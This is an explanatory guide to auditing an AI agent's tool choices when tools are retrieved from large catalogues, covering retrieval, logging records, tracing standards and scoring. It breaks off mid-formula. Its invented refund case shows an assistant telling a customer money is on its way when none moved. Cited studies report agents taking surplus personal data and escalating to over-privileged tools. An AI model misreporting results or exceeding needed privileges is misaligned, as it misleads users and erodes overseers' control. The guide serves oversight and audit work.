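# Auditing which tool an AI agent chose and why, when tools are retrieved from a large catalogue

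## How an agent comes to call one tool among many

An AI agent is a language model that can act by calling tools, which are pieces of software that look up an order, send an email, query a database or edit a file. A simple agent has a handful of tools, but one that works across a company's systems may have hundreds or thousands. In that case, a search step usually shortlists a few at a time for the model to choose from. Auditing a tool choice means reconstructing it afterwards and judging it, which requires some knowledge of how search software and configuration narrow the options before the model chooses.

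### What the model sees of a tool

According to Anthropic's guide *How tool use works*, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software, not the model, then carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Most of that software belongs to the harness, which *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines as everything in an agent except the model: the loop that calls the model repeatedly, the tools, the permission checks, and the assembly of the context, which is the text the model reads before each answer.

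An agent's tools often come from outside the agent. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, agents connect to a server that sends the definitions of its tools in response to a `tools/list` request and runs one of them in response to a `tools/call` request. MCP does not specify how an application uses its model or manages the context, so two agents connected to the same servers may show their models quite different tools.

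A tool definition consists mainly of a name, a description and a schema for the parameters. An example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is `get_weather`, with the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one required parameter, a city name or zip code. The model cannot tell whether the code behind that name queries a weather service or returns random numbers because, as Anthropic explains, it receives only the schema and the results, never the implementation. Since the model chooses between tools by their definitions, it can pick a worse tool with a clear description over a better one with a vague description. If a description is wrong about the code, the model still has only that description to rely on.

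### A refund that moved no money

In an invented example, a shop's support assistant has 1,200 tools, and a customer asks it to cancel order 4417 and refund the money. The right tool is `issue_refund`, which is described as "Return a captured payment to the buyer and void the purchase" and takes the parameters `payment_id` and `amount`. The assistant instead calls `update_order_status`, described as "Set the status of a customer order, for example shipped, cancelled or refunded", and sets the status to "refunded". The call succeeds, and the assistant tells the customer that the money is on its way, although no money has moved.

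Between the customer's message and the changed status lie nine steps.

1. The catalogue holds every tool the agent could in principle call. The harness builds it by asking each connected server for its list. The people who configured the harness chose the servers, and a server may return a different list to a caller with different permissions, or a different list next week. The figure of 1,200 holds for one user at one moment.
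2. Search software turns the definitions into an index, a form it can search quickly. Whoever set up the search decided which fields go in. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the documentation of Claude's built-in search, lists tool names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions. An index can also go stale, so Model Context Protocol's *client best practices*, a guide for developers, advises rebuilding it whenever a server announces a change.
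3. The query is the text that the software compares with the index. In some designs the harness simply passes on the customer's message. In others the model writes the query, perhaps "change order status", and so shapes what it will be able to choose.
4. The search software ranks the tools against the query. The model takes no part in this step unless the search is itself a second model.
5. The harness, or the model provider's servers, cut the ranking off at some length and put the top definitions into the model's context, next to any tools that are always visible. All of these together form the shortlist. The tools that the search placed there are the ones it surfaced. Claude's built-in search returns up to five unless the model asks for a different number.
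6. The model chooses a tool from the shortlist, or calls none. There is one exception: the harness can force a particular tool, an option that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls useful for extracting structured data. An auditor should rule this out before looking for the model's reasons.
7. The model writes the arguments, here the order number and the status "refunded". Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* names wrong tools and wrong arguments as the most common failures, especially among tools with similar names.
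8. The harness executes the call or blocks it. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. The harness also has to work out which tool a name refers to, since names need be unique only within one server and two servers may both offer a `search`. A log of bare names may not show which code ran.
9. The tool returns a result or an error message. The harness adds it to the context, and the model either answers the customer or goes round again. In the refund case the result was "success", which was true of the status field, so nothing prompted a second attempt.

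### How search software ranks tools

The crudest method is pattern matching. The software keeps every definition that contains a given string or matches a regular expression, which is a template for strings. In the shop's catalogue, the pattern `refund` matches both tools, because "refunded" appears in the description of `update_order_status`. The pattern `order` matches `update_order_status` but misses `issue_refund`, whose definition refers to purchases and payments without using the word "order".

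BM25, a standard formula from text search, scores each definition by the words it shares with the query. Rare words add more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and the formula corrects for the length of the text. In a shop's tool catalogue, hundreds of definitions contain "order", so that word adds little, while "refund" adds a lot. `issue_refund` benefits from this only if the software splits names at the underscore. Otherwise, "refund" doesn't occur as a separate word anywhere in its definition.

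Embeddings let the software match tools to a query by meaning rather than by exact words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for each tool definition in advance and for each query as it arrives, then ranks the tools by cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two such lists point in the same direction. *ToolOmni* (2026), a system for tool use with large catalogues, retrieves tools this way. An embedding search has a fair chance of connecting "cancel the order" with "void the purchase". It also tends to place tools on the same subject close together, such as one that records a refund and one that pays it.

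Reranking helps separate such near neighbours. *MagicSelector* (2026) first runs an embedding search over the whole library to get a generous set of candidates. A cross-encoder, a model that processes the query and one tool definition together, then rescores each candidate. Scoring the full library this way would take too long. *MagicSelector* trains the reranker on "hard negatives", wrong tools that had scored highly, so that it learns distinctions the embedding search handles poorly. The reranker can move `issue_refund` from ninth place to first, but it cannot recover a tool that the embedding search did not return.

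Developers also combine these methods, or have a second, smaller language model do the search. According to the Model Context Protocol's guide, using a second model is usually very effective but may be more expensive than keyword or embedding search.

### Three designs

The simplest harness shows the model every tool. This removes steps two to five, along with the risk that a search misses a tool. The design is sensible for small sets, and Anthropic considers it typically faster than searching when there are fewer than about ten tools. As the catalogue grows, however, the tool definitions take up more of the context window. Anthropic counts about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) for the 58 tools of five common servers, before the user has typed anything, and reports that choices get worse at 30 to 50 tools. The Model Context Protocol guide suggests switching to search once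 definitions fill a set share of the context window, for example 1 to 5 percent.

A second design uses the user's request to retrieve a shortlist of tools. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, describe it as the typical pipeline: the software finds the tools most similar to the request, the harness inserts their names, descriptions and parameters into the prompt, and the model picks one. The shortlist depends on the customer's wording, which differs from the wording of tool descriptions. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) calls this the dominant approach and cites recent work in which embeddings alone could not bridge the gap between request and documentation. One remedy is to have the model draft a plan or rewrite the request before the search runs. Without such help, the model cannot tell that a tool is missing. If `issue_refund` is not on the list, `update_order_status`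 may well be the most reasonable choice left.

In the third design, the model searches for tools itself during the task. The harness gives it a search tool and defers most other tools, keeping their full definitions out of the context until a search loads them. The model decides whether to search, what words to use, and when it has found enough. *ToolOmni*, for instance, lets the model issue several queries and then select from the results. Anthropic allows up to 10,000 deferred tools in one request.

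When the model writes its own search query, the source of an error is harder to identify. Suppose the model misreads a customer's refund request as a matter of order status and searches for "update order status". The search software correctly returns tools that match the query, and `issue_refund` is not among them. This looks like a retrieval failure, but it began with the model's misreading of the request.

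Products also differ in what they hide from the model when a tool is deferred. In OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model still sees the name and description of a function that developers have deferred individually, and the search mostly adds the parameter schema. When developers have put functions into a group, the model at first sees only the group's name and description. An assistant would therefore have seen `issue_refund` from the start if it had been deferred individually, but might have seen only a group name such as "payments" if it had been grouped.

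Most real systems mix the designs. Anthropic advises developers to keep the three to five most frequently used tools permanently loaded and to defer the rest. A shop would likely keep `update_order_status` loaded so that the model could call it directly, but the model would have to search for `issue_refund` first. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, tools found by a search stay available until the software condenses the part of the conversation containing that search, so the same agent can have different tools available at different turns.

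Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents as it stood in July 2026 and found that three use the third design, deferring tools. Claude Code searches by keyword or loads a tool by its exact name. OpenAI's Codex defers MCP tools by default and ranks them with BM25. Hermes, from Nous Research, also uses BM25, but only when the definitions from MCP servers and plugins would take up more than 10 percent of the context window. OpenCode has an experimental variant in which the model writes scripts that run against the MCP catalogue. Barbaste and colleagues do not count Mistral Vibe, because its similarly named setting delays only the connection to servers and leaves every tool visible afterwards.

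The April edition of the study had found deferred tools only in Claude Code. The rise from one to three slightly overstates the speed of the change, because Hermes joined the sample only in July; among the eight agents in both editions, the count went from one to two. Three of eleven is still a minority, and coding agents are a narrow sample, many with a few dozen built-in tools or fewer. But the three include the flagship coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and tool search is now on by default in most configurations of Anthropic's agent kit. An auditor can't take any design for granted. With a threshold like the one in Hermes, connecting one more server can switch an agent from showing its model every tool to using tool search.

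The study also found that Claude Code, Codex and Hermes all search for tools by matching words, whereas the systems in the research literature mostly use embeddings. Test results for an embedding retriever may therefore not apply to the agent under audit.

### What an audit has to establish

An audit of the refund case has four questions to answer, starting with which tool the agent called. The answer should include the server, the version of the tool's definition and the arguments, because the name `update_order_status` alone doesn't identify exactly what ran.

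To diagnose a failure, an auditor needs to know which tools were on the model's shortlist. The failure is a retrieval miss if no tool on the shortlist could do the job, and a selection error if `issue_refund` was there but the model didn't choose it. The customer's experience is the same in both cases, and a log that records only calls can't distinguish them. They need very different repairs, though, because rewriting the model's instructions can't help it choose a tool it never saw.

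The model may have picked this tool because the description contains the word "refunded", because the tool was at the top of the list, or because of an instruction elsewhere in the context. The model's own explanation is one piece of evidence among several, and it may be wrong.

A call can be right for the task but not permitted. The shop might let its assistant change any order's status but require a person's approval to pay out more than 50 dollars. For a 400-dollar order, `issue_refund` would then have been the right tool, but the assistant would not have been allowed to call it on its own and should have passed the customer to a member of staff.

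## What to record about each tool choice

The simplest record a harness can keep is a log of the calls it executes. For the shop's refund, that log would hold one line with the time, the name `update_order_status`, order 4417, the new status "refunded" and the word "success". An auditor couldn't tell from this line whether the failure was a retrieval miss or a selection error, or what caused a miss. The index may have lacked `issue_refund` because nobody rebuilt it after connecting the payments server, in which case rebuilding it would fix the problem. Or the search may have ranked `issue_refund` ninth when the harness loaded only the top five, in which case the fix would be a better search or a longer shortlist.

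Some choices leave no entry in the tool-call log. A tool search can fail, a permission rule can block the call, or the model can conclude that it has no suitable tool and apologise to the customer. Any of these may be the mistake the auditor is looking for.

The harness has to record the shortlist of tools when the model chooses, because an auditor can't count on rebuilding it later. By the time a customer complains, the servers may have changed their tools and the shop may have rebuilt its index, so the same query may return a different list.

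### The fields of a sufficient record

Each record covers one choice, meaning one point at which the model called a tool, or could have called one and didn't.

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Request and context | What did the user want, and what else had the model read? |
| Search query | What did the search software look for, and did the model or the harness write the query? |
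| Ranked results with scores | Did the search find a suitable tool, and how close was it to the cutoff? |
| Shortlist, in order | Which definitions could the model see? |
| Tools pinned or loaded earlier | How did each tool get onto the shortlist? |
| Versions or hashes of the catalogue, index and definitions | What exactly did each tool name stand for that day? |
| Model and settings | Which model chose, and did the harness force a tool? |
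| Chosen tool and arguments | What did the model ask for, and what did the harness run? |
| Stated reason | What did the model write about its choice? |
| Permission | Which rule or person allowed or blocked the call? |
| Result | What did the tool return? |

The record should include ranked results past the cutoff, perhaps to fiftieth place. If it lists only the five tools that reached the model, an auditor can't distinguish a tool in ninth place from one that is missing from the index. An identifier and a score are enough for each entry. The record also has to name the search method, because a score of 0.47 from an embedding search isn't comparable to the same score from BM25.

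The harness should record the shortlist in its own field, even if it already logs search results, because some tools on the shortlist don't come from the latest search. It should also record the order of the tools, since a tool's position may have affected the model's choice.

To record the context, the harness should save the text it sent to the model rather than the conversation the customer saw. The two differ once the harness condenses old messages or adds instructions, and an instruction such as "keep order statuses up to date" might fully explain the choice.

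The harness stores each tool definition once, under its hash, and puts only the hash in the record of each choice. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text, and any change to the text produces a different hash. An auditor can use it to look up the exact wording the model saw and to notice when a server later changes a definition. Copying the definitions into every record would make the log very large. Anthropic's figures for five common servers work out at about 950 tokens per definition. At that rate, the shop's 1,200 tools would add over a million tokens, or a few megabytes of text, for every choice.

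The record should include the call both as the model wrote it and as the harness executed it, because the harness may have had to decide which server a tool name referred to.

### The record of the refund

Suppose the shop runs its own embedding search and lets the model write the queries. The record of the failed refund might look like this, with the hashes shortened and most of the ranking left out.

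```
Choice         conversation 88213, turn 3, second model answer
Request        "Cancel order 4417 and refund the money."
Context        9,400 tokens, stored separately, hash 5b0e
Search query   "change order status to refunded" (model)
Search method  embedding index 31, built from catalogue 212
Results        1  update_order_status   0.71
               2  get_order_status      0.66
               3  list_order_events     0.58
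               4  archive_order         0.55
               5  add_order_note        0.53
               -- cutoff --
               9  issue_refund          0.47
Shortlist      tool_search, look_up_order, contact_staff,
               get_customer, then results 1 to 5
Origin         first three always loaded; get_customer loaded
               by a search in turn 1; the rest by this search
Versions       catalogue 212 (1,200 tools);
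               update_order_status, hash a91c
Model          name requested, name returned, temperature 1.0,
               no forced tool
Call           orders server, update_order_status,
               order_id 4417, status "refunded"
               (executed as written)
Stated reason  "I'll set the order to refunded so that the
               customer gets the money back."
Permission     allowed by rule 14: status changes need no approval
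Result         success
```

The auditor can rule out a stale index, because index 31 comes from the current catalogue and contains `issue_refund`. None of the nine tools on the shortlist could return money, so this was a retrieval miss. The query may have contributed, since the model wrote it without mentioning a payment.

Even with this record, the auditor has to look up the order in the shop's payment ledger to find out that the customer received nothing. The record should therefore include whatever identifiers the shop's other systems use.

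### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft return

A shop that runs its own search can log every field in the example. If a provider runs the search, the shop gets only what the provider returns and has to capture the rest itself.

With Anthropic's built-in search, the response contains Claude's query, the names of the tools the search returned and then the tool call. It doesn't include scores or any tools below the cutoff. It also omits the tool definitions, because Anthropic's servers expand each name into the full definition before Claude reads it. The developer supplied those definitions in the request, so an auditor can match each name to its definition if the harness saved the request. In the regular-expression variant, the auditor can also rerun Claude's pattern on the saved definitions to see which tools matched. Matching is case-sensitive by default, so the pattern `refund` would miss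 a tool whose definition contains only "Refund".

In this design, a search still returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, when its pattern is malformed or longer than 200 characters, when it hits a rate limit, or when the service is down. The error is in the response body, so a monitor that checks only status codes will miss it, and Claude may carry on with the tools it already has. The harness should log the error code from the body of each search result. It should also keep a running list of loaded tools, because an auditor who looks only at the latest search will undercount the tools on the shortlist.

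OpenAI's response includes more about the definitions. It contains a `tool_search_call` followed by a `tool_search_output`, which lists the loaded tools with their full definitions but again without scores. In OpenAI's example of a search on its own servers, the call contains only the name of a tool group, `crm`, and no query text. An auditor would learn which group the model opened, but not what it was searching for. To find out what the model could see before it searched, the auditor needs the saved request. If the shop had described its payments group as "invoices and billing", that might explain why the model never opened it.

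Developers can also have their own application look up tools. The application may then return tools that weren't in the original request, and only the application can log the candidates and their scores. OpenAI's Agents API automatically defers loading MCP tools where the model supports it, so the model may not have seen every tool even if the shop's code has no tool-search setting.

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, keeps tools in collections called toolboxes. Microsoft's *Enable tool search in a toolbox (preview)* explains that the model initially sees two general tools, `tool_search` and `call_tool`, along with any pinned ones. The model sends `tool_search` a description of what it needs, receives matching definitions, and runs the tool it wants through `call_tool`. According to Microsoft's developer publication *Command Line*, found tools are called this way because many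 agent runtimes refuse calls to tools that weren't in the original list. Every call to a found tool therefore has the name `call_tool`, and the real tool is identified in the arguments. A harness that logs names without arguments would record a refund and a change of address identically.

In Foundry, developers can also attach extra search keywords to a tool. The search uses them for ranking, but the model never sees them. If someone had given `update_order_status` the keyword "refund", an auditor reading only the definitions couldn't explain its high rank. Such keywords can matter a great deal. In Microsoft's own tests, tuned search text raised the retrieval hit rate by about 56 percent. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the toolbox configuration, which Foundry keeps in numbered versions.

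An auditor can't reconstruct the shortlist from the version number alone, because Foundry also pins the tools each user calls most often and unpins them as the user's habits change. Two employees who type the same request on the same day may start with different tools, so the harness has to save the tool list it received for that user at that time, along with every search result. Microsoft still labels the feature a preview and advises against using it in production.

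### What the OpenTelemetry conventions leave optional

A company with agents from several vendors will want its records in one format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardises how software reports on its own operation, and many coding assistants already support it. It records each timed operation as a span, an entry with named attributes. In a trace from OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, one span covers the agent's whole run and contains a separate span for each model call and each tool execution.

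By default, OpenTelemetry's generative AI traces contain model names, token counts and durations, but no prompts or tool arguments. Many of the fields an auditor needs are "opt-in", so the software leaves them out until someone switches them on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describe the attributes in detail.

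| Part of the record | OpenTelemetry attribute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
| Request and context | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Opt-in |
| Search query | `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text` | Opt-in |
| Results with scores | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Opt-in |
| Available tool definitions | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Opt-in |
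| Tool arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-in |
| Tool result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |
| Permission decision | None on these spans | |
| Version of the index | None on these spans | |

Even with everything switched on, the shortlist may still be unclear. The attribute for definitions covers the tools "available to the GenAI agent or model", which with deferred tools could mean either the whole catalogue or only the tools a search has loaded. Software that copies the tool list from the request sent to Anthropic would record all 1,200 definitions, and the auditor couldn't tell from them which ones Claude saw. OpenTelemetry wrote the retrieval attributes with document searches in mind, so although a developer can use them for tool search, a vendor's software may not.

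The conventions are also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. The table above follows the text from before the move. According to a vendor's version history (Greptime, 2026), version 1.38 added tool definitions and version 1.40 added the retrieval span. But OpenTelemetry told developers whose software used version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old format as the default, so an agent can support OpenTelemetry and have no standard field for a tool search.

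Vendor support is growing but uneven. Anthropic began a public beta of trace export from its Claude Platform in October 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, uses Claude Code as an example of telemetry that may need remapping, even though Claude Code sets many of the standard attributes itself. Supporting a new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, and OpenTelemetry is testing whether AI agents can do much of that work (*Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions*, 2026). An auditor should ask for a sample trace and check it field by field before relying on a vendor's traces.

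### Hash-chained logs

A company under audit usually holds its own logs and could alter them. A hash-chained log makes alterations easier to detect. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source Python package that writes each of an agent's actions as one line in a file, together with the hash of the previous line. If the refund call is on line 40, for example, line 41 contains the hash of line 40. If someone later changes "refunded" to "shipped" on line 40, its hash will no longer match the one on line 41, and anyone with the file can check this.

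Someone who controls the whole file can hide a changed or deleted record, though, by recomputing every later hash in the chain. Zorz notes that an operator could remove a day's records this way, but overstates the protection by saying that a chain the operator holds alone proves that no record was altered.

The remedy is to have a witness, a party outside the operator's control, regularly store the number of records and the latest hash. Once the witness has stored a count of 5,000 and the latest hash, the operator can't change or remove any of those 5,000 records without causing a mismatch. Newer records are unprotected until the witness next stores a hash, so if it does this once a day, the operator has up to a day to rewrite the record of a tool choice.

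Even with a witness, the chain can't prove that the harness recorded every choice or recorded them correctly. If the harness mistakenly logs the search results as the shortlist, the chain preserves the mistake. An auditor can test for gaps by comparing the log with a record the harness doesn't write, such as the shop's order database or the search count in Anthropic's responses.

### The EU AI Act

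The EU AI Act makes logging a legal duty for some agents. Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk and monitor how it works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

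High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness, and AI that is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery. A shop assistant that handles refunds probably falls outside both groups. It might fall into the Annex III group if the shop connected a tool for deciding which customers may buy on credit, so an auditor should check the catalogue before concluding that Article 12 doesn't apply. The article doesn't mention tool searches or shortlists, and a company could comply with its wording and still be unable to explain why an agent chose a particular tool.

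The Act as adopted in 2024 set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company should therefore take its date from the current consolidated text rather than the 2024 version.

### Personal data and retention

A full record contains personal data from the customer's messages and the tool arguments. Tool results can add personal data that the task didn't require. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks with synthetic records. The study defined in advance which data each task needed, then checked whether any tool result contained other personal data, for instance because an agent had requested all of a patient's details when it needed only two laboratory values.

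Agents took in more data than they needed in 7 percent of cases with Llama 3.2 3B, the lowest figure, and in 52 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, the highest. Agents that completed more tasks generally also took in more surplus data, though GPT-5.1 completed 86 percent of its tasks and took in surplus data in only 21 percent of cases. Zhang and colleagues built each case around an opportunity to take too much, so the percentages aren't everyday rates, and newer models may behave differently. But a harness that stores complete tool results will also store any surplus data they contain.

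For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping sensitive content in separate storage and putting only a reference to it in the trace. The shop could then keep names, ranks, scores, hashes and permission decisions for years, and delete messages, arguments and results after some months. Afterwards, an auditor could still establish that `issue_refund` came ninth and never reached the model, but could no longer read the request to judge whether it was the right tool. The shop should therefore keep the content at least as long as customers can dispute a payment. It also shouldn't limit the records to a random sample, because the disputed refund may not be in it. Under OpenTelemetry's design, software that passes content to separate storage should do so whether or not the trace is in the sample.

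Halo-record is stricter and never stores raw arguments. It stores their hashes and a summary, after using pattern matching to remove common formats of secrets and personal data from the summary. Pattern matching will catch a card number more reliably than a customer's remark about an illness. Hashing alone doesn't guarantee privacy either, because anyone who knows that an order number has four digits can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match, unless the software mixes a secret value into the hash. The approach also limits an audit, since nobody can read the model's search query from its hash.

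Some companies have contracts under which the model provider doesn't store their data after returning a response, and Anthropic's tool search is eligible for this arrangement. The shop can still keep its own copy, but if its harness doesn't save the query and results when they arrive, the shop can't get them from Anthropic later.

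## Deciding whether the chosen tool was right

A complete record shows the auditor that the assistant called `update_order_status` and which other tools it could see. To judge the call, the auditor also needs a standard, which someone who knows the shop's business has to write.

Most of the standard is a reference answer, which gives the tools and arguments that would have done the job. For the refund, suppose the reference answer is to call `search_order` to find the payment behind order 4417, then `issue_refund` for the full amount. The reference also needs to list equivalent tools, so that the audit doesn't count any of them as wrong. If `look_up_order` also returns the payment number, it is as good a first step as `search_order`. An agent may favour one of the two for a poor reason, such as its place in the list of retrieved tools, which shows bias even though the choice is acceptable.

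The standard also needs a rule for when the agent should call no tool, or only tools that change nothing. The shop might want its assistant to ask a question when a customer has two open orders, and to pass the customer to staff when no tool can make the refund.

A verdict also depends on whether the auditor compares the call with the whole catalogue or only with the shortlist. The assistant should have called `issue_refund` if the comparison is with the whole catalogue, but should have searched again or called `contact_staff` if it is only with the shortlist. The auditor should record which comparison they used.

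### Four verdicts

| Verdict | Example from the shop | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | `issue_refund` is on the shortlist, but the agent sets the status to "refunded" | Reference answer and equivalent tools |
| Right tool, wrong arguments | The agent calls `issue_refund` with another customer's payment number | Expected arguments |
| Suitable tool, more permission than needed | The agent pays the refund with a tool that can edit any entry in the payment ledger | A ranking of tools by privilege |
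| Abstaining was right | No tool on the shortlist can return money, but the agent changes the order anyway | The rule for calling no tool |

Excess permission is easy to miss because the task can still succeed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that an auditor can apply at each step. A choice is over-privileged if a tool with lower privilege was also sufficient for the task and the agent had not yet had reason to rule it out. For example, an agent fails this test if it answers a question about tomorrow's meetings with a tool that also opens emails and files when a calendar reader was available.

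Yang and colleagues' benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios with six simulated tools each. All six can complete the task, but three have more privileges than it needs. The lower-privilege tools at first return a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Six of the eleven models tested moved to a higher-privilege tool too early in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Everyday rates will be lower where tools rarely fail. An auditor looking for this fault should start with the calls that follow an error.

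The count also depends on when a tool is considered ruled out. Yang and colleagues rule out an ordinary tool after one failure. However, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* that in ToolPrivBench, a second call to the same tool would have succeeded. They therefore count separately the cases where the agent chooses a higher-privilege tool first, calls one before it has tried every ordinary tool, or calls one at any point.

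In tests on eight models, adding each tool's privilege level to its description cut premature use of higher-privilege tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most of the models, though, the agents mainly escalated later rather than not at all, so an auditor who counted only premature use would have overestimated the improvement.

Ranking the tools also takes judgement. Parkinson and colleagues classed tools as read, write or administer, and an independent rater agreed with them on 82 percent of 150 tools. Most disagreements were over whether a tool that writes data should count as an administrator's tool. The shop should settle such cases before anyone judges a tool call.

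### Scoring calls against a reference

An auditor with thousands of runs to judge needs a score that software can compute. The strictest option accepts only the reference calls in the reference order. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) compares only the names of the called tools and ignores the order. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that match a call in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

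Suppose in a later run the assistant calls `search_order`, `update_order_status` and `issue_refund`. Two of its three calls match the reference, so precision is 2/3. It made both reference calls, so recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. Other runs show that an auditor can learn little about the refund from this score.

| Calls in the run | Precision | Recall | F1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_order`, `update_order_status`, `issue_refund` | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 | Refund paid |
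| `search_order`, `issue_refund`, `issue_refund` | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 | Refund paid twice |
| `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | Refund paid |
| `search_order`, `update_order_status` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | No refund |

The run with `look_up_order` takes a valid route but scores no better than the run that moved no money. The auditor can fix this by accepting either lookup tool as a match. The double refund is harder to fix because the formula counts every extra call the same, whether it reads a status or pays out 400 dollars.

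A reference also fits only one set of tools. In a smart-home task by Paschalides and colleagues, switching on a house's night security takes eight calls with single-purpose tools, three with tools that each cover a kind of task, and five with one tool, `smart_home`, that does everything. The shop would have to rewrite its references whenever a server splits or merges its tools. An agent with only `smart_home` could also match every name in the reference while requesting all the wrong operations. The same problem arises in Microsoft Foundry unless the auditor first extracts the real tool's name from the arguments of `call_tool`.

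Paschalides and colleagues score arguments and task completion separately from tool choice. The argument score is the share of required values that the agent got right. An auditor should also keep these scores separate, since an agent can get a perfect F1 for tool choice and still refund the wrong customer. When the agent should have called no tool, the reference set is empty and recall is zero divided by zero, so those cases need a separate test.

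### Scoring by effects

The auditor can check what each run changed instead of comparing calls. For the refund, the required effect is one entry in the payment ledger that returns the full amount for order 4417. A second payout, or a payout on any other order, is a forbidden effect. The two runs that paid once pass this test, and the others fail.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) builds such tests automatically. An agent pursues a goal on live MCP servers, and if it succeeds, a language model condenses the run into checkpoints. Some checkpoints require a call to any one of several interchangeable tools, with a condition on the arguments if necessary. Others require a certain value to appear in a tool's result. A task can also forbid certain effects, and any one of them fails the run. The order of steps matters only where one depends on another. Software then scores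 the original run against its own checkpoints and discards the task if a required effect is missing, which removes about a quarter of the draft tasks.

Of the 4,651 checkpoints that require a call, 15.5 percent accept more than one tool, and some accept as many as twelve. A reference that named only one tool per step would have been too narrow for these. But the call checkpoints still depend on someone's list of equivalent tools, so checking the ledger directly gives stronger evidence where the auditor can do it.

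Human reviewers checked 750 scored runs of one model and agreed with 74 percent of the automatic verdicts overall, but with about 95 percent of the passes. Most of the mistakes were therefore good runs that the software had failed. One likely reason is that the benchmark replays recorded results, so any call the original agent never made returns an error, and a new route fails even if it would have worked. A person should review the failed runs before the auditor reports them as errors.

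Effects are also better evidence of how the run went than of whether the agent chose the right tool. If an agent calls `issue_refund` while the payment provider is down, the choice was correct even though no refund goes through. An agent that edits the ledger directly can produce the right entry while using far more permission than it needed. The auditor therefore has to read the effects alongside the record of calls.

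### A language model as judge

Someone has to write down the effects for each kind of request, and customers ask for things nobody foresaw. For those cases, an auditor can have a language model read the trace and judge it. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among several judges, each with its own prompt, and one of them scores only tool selection. GPA stands for goal, plan and action.

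This judge receives the trace with repeated messages removed, a description of how the agent works, and a few examples of selection errors. The prompt requires it to copy out the name, description and parameters of every available tool before listing any problems, and to cite the step where each problem occurred. It then gives a score from 0 to 3, where 3 means that the agent consistently picked the most suitable tool, followed any instruction to use a particular one, and didn't use tools when it didn't need them. The judge must ignore wrong arguments, misread results and wasted calls, which other judges score. The prompt doesn't mention permissions, so the shop would have to add them. The shop would also have to supply the shortlist, because a judge that reads the full catalogue will fault the model for not choosing `issue_refund`.

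Jia and colleagues tested the judge, running on Claude Sonnet 4, on traces from an agent that researches questions on the web. On 59 test traces, its scores agreed with a person's in 86.8 percent of cases when grouped into three bands, and the correlation was 0.895. On a development set of similar size, agreement was 71.9 percent and the correlation was 0.663, so neither pair of figures is very reliable. Repeated runs gave nearly the same scores.

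Experts had marked 281 errors in the test traces, and annotators traced 104 of these at least partly to tool selection. The judge caught 101 of the 104 but identified the right step for only 67. Its precision was 0.65. Jia and colleagues partly blame gaps in the experts' annotations, but their figures imply that the judge flagged 156 of the 281 errors, and that 55 of those were real errors of another kind, such as a bad argument. The precision therefore measures how often the judge mistook another error for a selection error, not how often it would flag a sound choice. The auditor needs the second number to estimate an error rate.

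### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose the shop's judge flags 12 percent of tool choices as wrong. The auditor has compared the judge's verdicts with people's on a sample of choices, called a calibration set. In that sample, the judge flagged 80 percent of the wrong choices (its sensitivity) and marked 95 percent of the right ones as right (its specificity).

The flags come from two sources, wrong choices that the judge caught and right choices that it flagged by mistake. The flagged rate is therefore sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to model judges:

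```
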